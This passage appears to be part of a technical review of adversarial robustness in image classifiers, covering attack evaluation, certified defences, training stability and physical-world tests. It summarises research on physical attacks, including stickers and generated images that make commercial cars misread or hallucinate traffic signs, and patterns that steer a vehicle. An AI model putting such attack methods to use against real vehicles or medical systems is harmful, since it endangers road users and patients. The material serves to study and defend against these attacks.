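Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, since adversarial examples made on another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. But a defence can hide its gradients without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

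In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise with thirteen newer defences. By then, inventors knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Many had done so, but better adaptive attacks still broke their defences. An inventor's failure to break their own defence is thus weak evidence that it works, because the result depends on how hard and cleverly they tried.

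The measured accuracy of a defence also depends on how testers combine the results of several attacks. If two attacks each succeed on half the images, but on opposite halves, counting an image as safe only if it survives both attacks gives the correct accuracy of 0%, whereas reporting the lower of the two accuracies gives 50%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is an attempt to make the test independent of the inventor's effort. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Torp and colleagues list them:

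- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on ratios of differences between logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack uses different losses because one can work where another fails. If the correct class's logit exceeds the others by 200, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. A ratio of logit differences stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by 100, so scaling them up doesn't make its gradient vanish. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

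RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes classifiers that have zero input gradients, give random outputs, or run an optimisation loop on every input. These exclusions correspond closely to the three ways of hiding gradients in the table above. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, because developers could tune a defence to AutoAttack.

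### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models. The most robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), and no model on these leaderboards is newer than 2024. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a higher ImageNet score.

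*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the AutoAttack score of the 2018 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports what was then the ImageNet record. The undefended network is from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). All budgets are in the L-infinity norm.

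| Data and budget | Model | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended (Salvatore and colleagues) | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | about 87% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, 2022 | 74.36% | 38.61% |
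| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | – | 71.0% |

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary classifiers have reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and found average gaps of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no accuracy was available for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons used the same design.

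The last 1.6 points of the CIFAR-10 record deserve some caution. Amini and colleagues took the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and, without retraining it, added an operation before each activation function that replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. This is meant to block small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also sets the gradient to zero for those values. AutoAttack alone can't show how much of the gain is real robustness. The natural check is to use a smooth replacement for the operation in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding.

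### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because researchers had not trained on a large enough scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lowered both B and E.

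According to the fit, network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate, and the previous record-holding network was too large and trained on too little data. A network with less than a third as many weights beat it by about one percentage point with the same amount of computation. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, also beat the old record. The 73.71% result came from a larger network trained on 500 million samples.

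The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching the researchers' estimate of the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer matched what people saw. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human and GPT-4 judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

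This is good evidence that the standard budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, but weaker evidence for a ceiling of exactly 90%. The attacks targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness to the worst possible change. The predicted ceiling is also a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method, and its match with the human figure could be partly a coincidence.

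Later results don't test the prediction, because the CIFAR-10 record has risen only to 75.28%. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues improved on the previous record by 11.4 points by training a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then finished with a short phase on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a smaller test, halving the width and height of the images during the long phase cut that phase's computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

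Even the most robust networks classify many meaningless images as familiar objects. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. For an undefended network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer dimensions when the network had higher robust accuracy, but even for the best networks the number was far higher than for the photographs. The measure partly restates the problem, because random noise already fills nearly all the dimensions, so the result will be high whenever a small change to the noise is enough to make the network confident.

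### Whether the standard attack is still reliable

AutoAttack can fail badly on kinds of defence it was not built for. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) tests defences that give each real class an extra "dummy" class. If the network chooses the dummy class for cats, the defence converts the answer back to "cat". An ordinary attack can move a cat image from the cat class to its dummy class, so the defence still answers "cat".

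On CIFAR-10, one such defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack's 4,900 steps. An attack that pushed images away from both the real class and its dummy class at once reduced accuracy to about 32% in 100 steps, and a longer version reduced it to about 29.5%. Running AutoAttack for longer would not have solved the problem, because it was optimising the wrong objective.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Easy detection could help a system that screens its inputs, but it doesn't make the classifier itself more accurate.

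Automatic checks can help decide which defences need a tailored attack. In *Auto-ART* (2026), a test for hidden gradients detected 11 of 12 known cases, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. The paper also includes a screening score that ordered about 91% of pairs among ten models the same way as AutoAttack and ran about 30 times faster.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradient directions. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished these networks better. A smooth loss curve and stable gradient directions therefore do not prove that an attack has found the worst perturbation.

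### Cheaper adversarial training

Most attempts to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training either reuse gradients between steps or take fewer attack steps. Using only one attack step saves the most computation, but robustness can then suddenly collapse during training. Other methods drop the attack and penalise steep or sharply curved loss around each input, which still requires derivatives with respect to the input.

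In August 2026, Johnson and Rim published a method that needs no such derivatives. It penalises the network's response to changes along the few sensitive input directions mentioned in the section on attack experiments. The method can find these directions with only a forward pass, because a ReLU network is exactly linear while the same units stay active, and switching one unit on or off changes this linear function along a single input direction.

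Computing the penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 attack steps, and training took about a ninth of the computation of 40-step adversarial training. The resulting networks matched the robustness of those from 40-step training for L2 changes of up to 1.2% of the input's length, and of those from 3-step training up to 2%. Larger changes switch so many units that the linear description is no longer accurate, and ordinary adversarial training does better there. All the experiments used MNIST, so it is unknown whether the method also reduces computation this much for larger images.

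### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the network's answer. One method bounds how much each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies the bounds. The product is usually far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. If ten layers can each double a change but typically enlarge it by only 20%, the bound is 1,024-fold while the actual growth is about sixfold. Johnson and Rim point out that training a network to satisfy such bounds restricts it more than robustness requires.

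Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, which runs f on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common answer. This avoids multiplying layer bounds. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact radius around an input within which g's answer is certified not to change.

Suppose f answers "cat" with probability p > ½ when noise is added to x. An attacker now shifts x by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the most from this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best way to distinguish two distributions. For a flat boundary, the noise matters only along δ, and the probability of "cat" after the shift is

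Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Every other classifier does at least as well. The probability stays above ½, and g still answers "cat", as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and f classifies 950 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image as "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least about 92.5%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.925) is 1.44, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36.

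More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides detail, so f makes more mistakes and p falls. Each prediction requires many passes through the network, a thousand in this example. The guarantee is statistical, so at 99.9% confidence per image, up to about ten of 10,000 certificates could be expected to be wrong. The guarantee covers only g, so it doesn't protect someone who uses f without the noise.

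Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified at a given budget. Apart from statistical error, it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If 40% of images are correctly classified and certified, and 55% are still classified correctly under every attack tried, the true figure for that classifier lies between 40% and 55%. Better attacks can lower the upper bound, though not below 40%, and better proofs can raise the lower bound.

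Such a comparison requires the same classifier, norm and budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if all of them can change, a certified L2 radius of 0.36 guarantees safety only for changes of up to 0.36/√3072, or about 1.7 brightness levels, per value. Covering the standard L-infinity budget of 8 levels would require a certified L2 radius of 1.74, almost five times as large.

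## Evidence linking training stability to input sensitivity

Training becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is too high. A trained network is sensitive when its output changes too steeply with the input. Instability and sensitivity are connected because the first layer multiplies weights by inputs.

### The first-layer relation

Suppose the first layer computes a = Wx, and let δ be the list of slopes of the network's output f with respect to a. (Elsewhere δ is an input perturbation, but here r takes that role.) For a single example, the chain rule gives

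∇_W f = δxᵀ and ∇ₓf = Wᵀδ

Both gradients contain δ. The first has length ‖δ‖‖x‖ and the second has length at most ‖W‖‖δ‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. Therefore

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖

The same relation holds for perturbations. Adding r to the input changes a by Wr, and so does adding Wrxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights. Every small input change has the same effect as some small weight change, so for given sizes of W and x, a network that tolerates all small weight changes also tolerates small input changes. The reverse isn't true, because Wᵀδ can be zero when δ is not.

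### From stable training to a bound on input gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this relation to show that stable training limits input gradients. They assume a network with one output and squared loss that fits every training example exactly. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, then equals the average of ‖∇_w f‖² over the training examples. Gradient descent can stay near such a solution only if no eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, so with p weights the trace is at most 2p/η. Combining this with the first-layer relation gives

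average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) × 2p/η

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights and xᵢ is the i-th training input. A larger learning rate lowers the limit.

This bound is too loose to certify a real network. With a million weights, η = 0.1 and ‖W₁‖ equal to the smallest input length, it allows a typical input slope of about 4,500, because it allows for maximum curvature in all million directions. If only ten directions had maximum curvature and the rest were flat, the same calculation would give 14.

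Ma and Ying also consider higher moments of the mini-batch noise, which depend on the batch size B. If the second moments are stable too, the average fourth power of the output's slope with respect to any one weight is at most 4B/η², so smaller batches also tighten the limit. Their robustness theorem extends these limits to inputs near the training examples. It includes an unspecified constant for how fast the gradients may grow near those examples, so it can't be used to calculate how far a particular image can safely be changed.

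In experiments, the relation is much closer than the bound suggests. Ma and Ying found that solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, both in a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Both gradients were smaller after training with large learning rates or small batches. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with learning rates from 0.05 to 0.2 and batch sizes from 8 to 32.

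### Rescaling the weights

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness can change while the function a network computes stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The two-weight network from the first section, with output w₁w₂x, shows the effect. The table gives three of its minima at x = 1.

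| w₁ | w₂ | Sharpness | Actual input slope | Limit calculated from sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | ¼ | 16.1 | 1 | 16 |
| ¼ | 4 | 16.1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The limit is valid in every row, but sharpness by itself reveals nothing about the input slope.

Ma and Ying reply that training rarely reaches solutions with such unbalanced layers, because small gradient steps nearly preserve the balance between neighbouring layers. In their network trained on pictures of clothing, the norm of the first-layer weights, ‖W₁‖, rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and then barely changed. This is a good reason to expect curvature and input sensitivity to rise and fall together within one training run.

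Comparisons between networks are less reliable. Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each combination of network and data set. In some combinations, networks with a higher first-layer limit were less sensitive, because the limit varied so much with ‖W₁‖. A version of the limit summed over all layers correlated positively with its matching measure of sensitivity in every combination. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, they found no correlation between curvature and input sensitivity until they adjusted for the sizes of the weights and inputs, and a few model families remained outliers. They also measured slopes at individual inputs, which don't show how many images a network still classifies correctly under attack.

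### Learning rate and accuracy under attack

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, varying one setting at a time, and measured their accuracy under two attacks. One attack transferred perturbations from ten other models. The other, a random search, could query the target network up to 500 times per image. Both used the standard perturbation budget of 8/255.

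| Learning rate | Unchanged images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

A higher learning rate improved protection against query attacks but removed all protection against transfer attacks. Zimmer and Karame attribute both results to smoothness. High learning rates lead to flatter minima and smoother responses to the input, so a query attack needs a larger perturbation. But the ten source models are also smooth, and perturbations transfer best between networks with similar gradients. Since the source models used the default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, some of the protection against transfer attacks at low rates may come simply from the target network differing from the source models.

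Batch size and momentum mattered less. In ensembles of networks trained on the full data set, accuracy under the query attack hardly changed as the batch size went from 32 to 2,048 or momentum from 0.8 to 0.99.

None of these figures is a worst case, since PGD reduces an ordinary ResNet-18 to almost zero accuracy at this budget. The learning rate therefore affected how easily a limited attacker found adversarial examples, but there is no sign that it removed them. The experiment also varied the learning rate rather than instability itself. A more direct test would use a training recipe that produces loss spikes with some random seeds but not others, and run the same strong attack on all the trained networks.

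### Flat regions with wrong answers

A network's loss can also be flat around an adversarial example. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study a measure called relative sharpness, which multiplies the trace of the last layer's Hessian by the squared size of its weights. For one input with cross-entropy loss, it equals

‖w‖² ‖φ‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

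where w holds the last layer's weights, φ is the layer's input and pⱼ is the probability of class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so a confident mistake looks as flat as a confident right answer. Walter and colleagues found that gradient attacks often move images out of sharper regions into large flat ones where the network is confidently wrong. They conclude that flatness gives robustness only close to the point where one measures it.

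Even their local guarantee has a gap, because, as Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, the proof treats the loss gradient as zero for every training example when only the average has to be zero. Suppose three examples share the input 1, and two have label 1 while the third has label 0. The best network gives label 1 a probability of ⅔, so the three gradients cancel even though none of them is zero. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the formula allows.

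The missing gradient term also matters in trained networks. Using five CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 images, Opazo shifted the last layer's input in the direction that raises the loss fastest. At all tested shifts up to 0.3% of that input's length, the loss rose by more than the formula's main curvature term in every case. Restoring the gradient term gives a valid bound, but only for changes to the last layer's input. A bound for changes to the image also requires a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify them.

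Opazo also shows that relative sharpness, which was meant to solve the rescaling problem, has a similar flaw. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every class shifts all the logits equally, so the predictions stay the same while the measure can grow without limit.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in one-step adversarial training mentioned in the section on defences, happens without any visible instability. Wong, Rice and Kolter described it in 2020. Accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to near zero, while the network becomes more resistant to the one-step attack used in training.

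Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, or pass through the training data. In a repeat run with frequent checkpoints, it fell from 44% to 11% in 100 batches, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and PGD perturbations dropped from 0.82 to zero.

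That drop explains how training fails. The one-step attack works only if following the slope at its starting point raises the loss after a full step. Once the network has changed the loss so that this no longer holds, the attack becomes harmless and the network is effectively training on clean images. Accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so a weak test can make the collapse look like an improvement.

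Pan then measured the training loss along straight lines from a running average of the weights to the current weights. Along lines ending at collapsed networks, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The loss therefore does almost nothing to pull the weights back, but this doesn't explain what pushes them towards collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) suggests that the network learns to treat the perturbation as a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, where a hidden pattern controls the answer. Both accounts could be right, since the backdoor account describes what the network learns and Pan's explains why training doesn't undo it.

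Most remedies change the attack or the loss. Wong and colleagues started the attack from a random point, and a later method, N-FGSM, uses random noise that can exceed the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) added a penalty that keeps the input gradient pointing in similar directions around each image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation across runs. All the figures come from Pan, who took most of them from an existing benchmark.

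| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step, no remedy | 37.3 ± 0.3% |
| Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% |
| Larger random noise (N-FGSM) | 47.8 ± 0.4% |
| Gradient alignment | 48.0 ± 0.6% |
| Pan's method, with resets | 50.5 ± 0.2% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% |

The first row isn't near zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, and that checkpoint can come from before the collapse. Averaging the weights raises the multi-step result by six points, so the one-step methods' results may also differ for reasons other than whether they prevent collapse.

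Pan's method checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value. With one random seed, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and lowered the final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. Resets don't stabilize plain one-step training, because the running average eventually drifts too, so Pan added penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. Two of four runs of this version collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, though with so few runs the true collapse rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. Training took about half as long as with the multi-step method.

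A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee a robust network, and neither does a falling loss on perturbed training images, even with stronger attacks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) describes adversarial training in which that loss keeps falling while the loss on perturbed test images eventually rises. Checking a validation set under PGD is much better, but one of Pan's collapsed runs passed that check and failed only on the test set.

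### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Some theorems suggest that better training cannot always solve the problem. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, studied inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from incomplete scanner measurements. They proved that for any whole number K above 2, there are classes of such problems for which accurate, stable networks exist, but no algorithm can compute one correct to K digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but only with arbitrarily many training examples, while a limited number is enough for K − 2 digits.

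The theorem assumes that the algorithm can read the data to any finite precision but never exactly. This matters even in a toy problem where the right output is 1 if a number c is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. For every c, some network always gives the right output. But if c is exactly zero, no finite number of digits can rule out a tiny negative value, so an algorithm can't determine which network to choose. The actual proof is more subtle, because its problems are well conditioned by standard measures.

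The impossibility result applies to specially constructed classes of problems and does not show how common they are in practice. It covers every possible algorithm, so making gradient descent more stable would not get around it. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) notes that this line of work also proves that accurate, stable networks can be computed under certain conditions, for example to reconstruct images from sparse Fourier measurements.

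*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, on many simple classification problems, any procedure that trains ReLU networks of a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. Accurate and stable networks exist for these problems, but their size must vary with the input.

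## Input sensitivity outside the benchmarks

The attacks described so far give the network exact pixel values. A camera adds blur, noise, glare and perspective, any of which could wipe out a change of a few brightness steps.

### Photographs of printed images

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, and ran the photographs through the network they had attacked. The table shows the network's accuracy on about 100 images per attack, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

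| Attack | Altered image, digital | Altered image, photographed | Original image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps, away from the true class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that was most effective on the digital files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Attacks with many steps produce finer patterns than one-step attacks, and blur, noise and image compression destroy finer patterns more easily. Changes in brightness and contrast had much less effect on both kinds of attack. The test conditions were mild: the lighting was indoor, the camera pointed almost straight at the page, and software straightened and cropped each picture.

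Kurakin and colleagues didn't account for printing when they designed their perturbations. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six images and a newer phone, and printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations, including the one-step ones. When the attack instead calculated its loss from the network's outputs on the photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six images are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that printing doesn't reliably protect a network from an attacker who plans for it.

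### Road signs, distance and angle

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs so that a classifier would classify them as "Speed Limit 45". They averaged the attack's loss over photographs from many distances and angles, confined the changes to the sign, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The resulting posters and stickers are visible, and some look like graffiti. A pixel under a black sticker can change by almost its full range of values, so the attack is "small" only in that people still recognise the sign as a stop sign.

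In stationary tests at 15 positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre, the poster and one set of stickers worked every time. The graffiti-like stickers worked at 10 of the 15. From a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the more successful stickers fooled the classifier in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. However, the researchers had cropped each image to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers' success rate fell to about 70%.

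Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car sees a sign from many distances, and that a perturbation works at only some of them. They printed altered stop signs on office paper and tested them on YOLO, a detector that finds objects in a whole scene. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference.

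YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which weakens that result. A coarser pattern, made to fool a sign classifier, was more effective at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. Each pattern therefore has a range at which it works best, and distance doesn't weaken every attack. None of these patterns was designed to work at several distances.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the same group then ran two standard detectors on the photographs and videos of Eykholt and colleagues, and reported that both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. A classifier gets a neat crop of the sign, whereas a detector draws its own imprecise box, so the pattern appears at a different position and scale each time. The group concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could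 fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack fooled the YOLO detector.

The objection about viewpoint has held up better. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, fixes an adversarial patch to an object in it, and renders it from other positions. In seven real scenes, success rates in the rendered images agreed with those in matching photographs to 99.3%. Across 87 further scenes, including driving scenes, a patch that worked from the view it was designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Designing patches for varied viewpoints widened that range.

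Yuan and Zhang also found a flaw in the common shortcut of pasting a patch onto a flat image and then rotating or shrinking it. For close, slanted views, this method can predict a high success rate where the real patch almost never works.

### Tests on cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how general such results are in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), using four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide stop signs or speed limit signs, designed the attack patterns using public neural networks, and drove each car past the signs at 5 miles per hour.

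Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer to other networks.

One possible reason is that a car can remember a sign. Three of the four models still registered a sign a full minute after the researchers had shown it for one to three seconds and then hidden it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car might detect it, while a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If a car has n independent chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds with probability p at each, the success rates are

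hiding a sign: pⁿ
faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has ten independent chances to see a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it all ten times in only 35% of drives. A fake sign that fools the detector just 10% of the time will fool it at least once in 65% of drives. Successive video frames aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference between the two attacks.

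Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though. Every attack failed on the one car that did not remember stop signs, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Poor transfer from the public networks to the cars' own software is probably another cause.

Fake signs have been much more effective. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or logos but that networks read as signs. In tests on a sunny afternoon, two commercial cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

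As the distance grew from under 5 metres to 25–30 metres, the fake stop sign's success rate fell from 100% to 17% on one version of YOLO but stayed at 100% on another detector, Faster R-CNN. These pictures are new images rather than slightly altered ones, so they don't measure sensitivity to small changes. They do show that networks and people differ in what they classify as a stop sign, much as the digit classifier's confident answers to random noise showed for digits.

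*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested steering rather than sign recognition. Researchers programmed a physical vehicle to drive straight, then showed its camera a sequence of patterns on a phone screen. The vehicle steered left, straight and right in response to the patterns, and it completed the whole sequence in both test environments. These patterns were also conspicuous, and the researchers had designed them to withstand changes in brightness, contrast, scale and blur.

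### Medical scans

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) scanners measure signals, and software reconstructs an image from them. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six neural networks that do this reconstruction. Almost invisible changes to the input could produce severe artefacts in the reconstruction. Some networks also blurred or lost small details added to the image, and some produced worse images when given more measurements.

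Some sensitivity is unavoidable in reconstruction. Suppose a scanner records one component of an image at a hundredth of its true strength. Any method that recovers this component has to multiply it by 100, which also multiplies any error in its measurement by 100. A fair test therefore has to compare networks with other methods on the same measurements.

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) compared standard neural networks with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image that fits the measurements and has few abrupt changes. The networks were about as stable as the classical method, both under random noise and under attacks designed for each method. Adding noise to the measurements during training was important for the networks' stability.

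The two studies are compatible, because they tested different networks trained in different ways. Antun and colleagues showed that published networks could fail badly, and Genzel and colleagues showed that using a network doesn't make such failures inevitable. The computability theorem in the previous section doesn't settle the matter either, since it concerns specially constructed problems.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that imitates human judgments of whether and where a faint object is visible in a CT image. Hospitals could use such a network to choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. A one-step attack changed the network's visibility score in up to 75% of cases without visibly altering the image. A slower attack, which looks for the smallest change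 needed to alter the score, succeeded in 52% of cases.

Adversarial training reduced the slower attack's success rate to 7% without reducing the network's agreement with human observers. This is encouraging, because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat. But the 7% figure may understate the network's vulnerability. The slower attack has no fixed perturbation budget, yet it failed on about half of the images even before adversarial training, which is one of the warning signs of hidden gradients described earlier. After adversarial training, the one-step attack still had a success rate of about 60% at a larger budget. The images showed a plastic test object rather than patients, so the clinical effect is unknown.

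### Noise, blur and weather

Small input changes can cause errors even when nobody designed them to. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, then a standard network, classified about 76% of the original pictures correctly but only about 39% of the damaged ones. Many of these changes are easy to see and far larger than an adversarial perturbation.

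Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that people handled most kinds of image distortion better than networks did. Training a network on one kind of distortion could make it better than people at handling that kind, but the improvement often did not carry over to another, even when the two looked alike to people.

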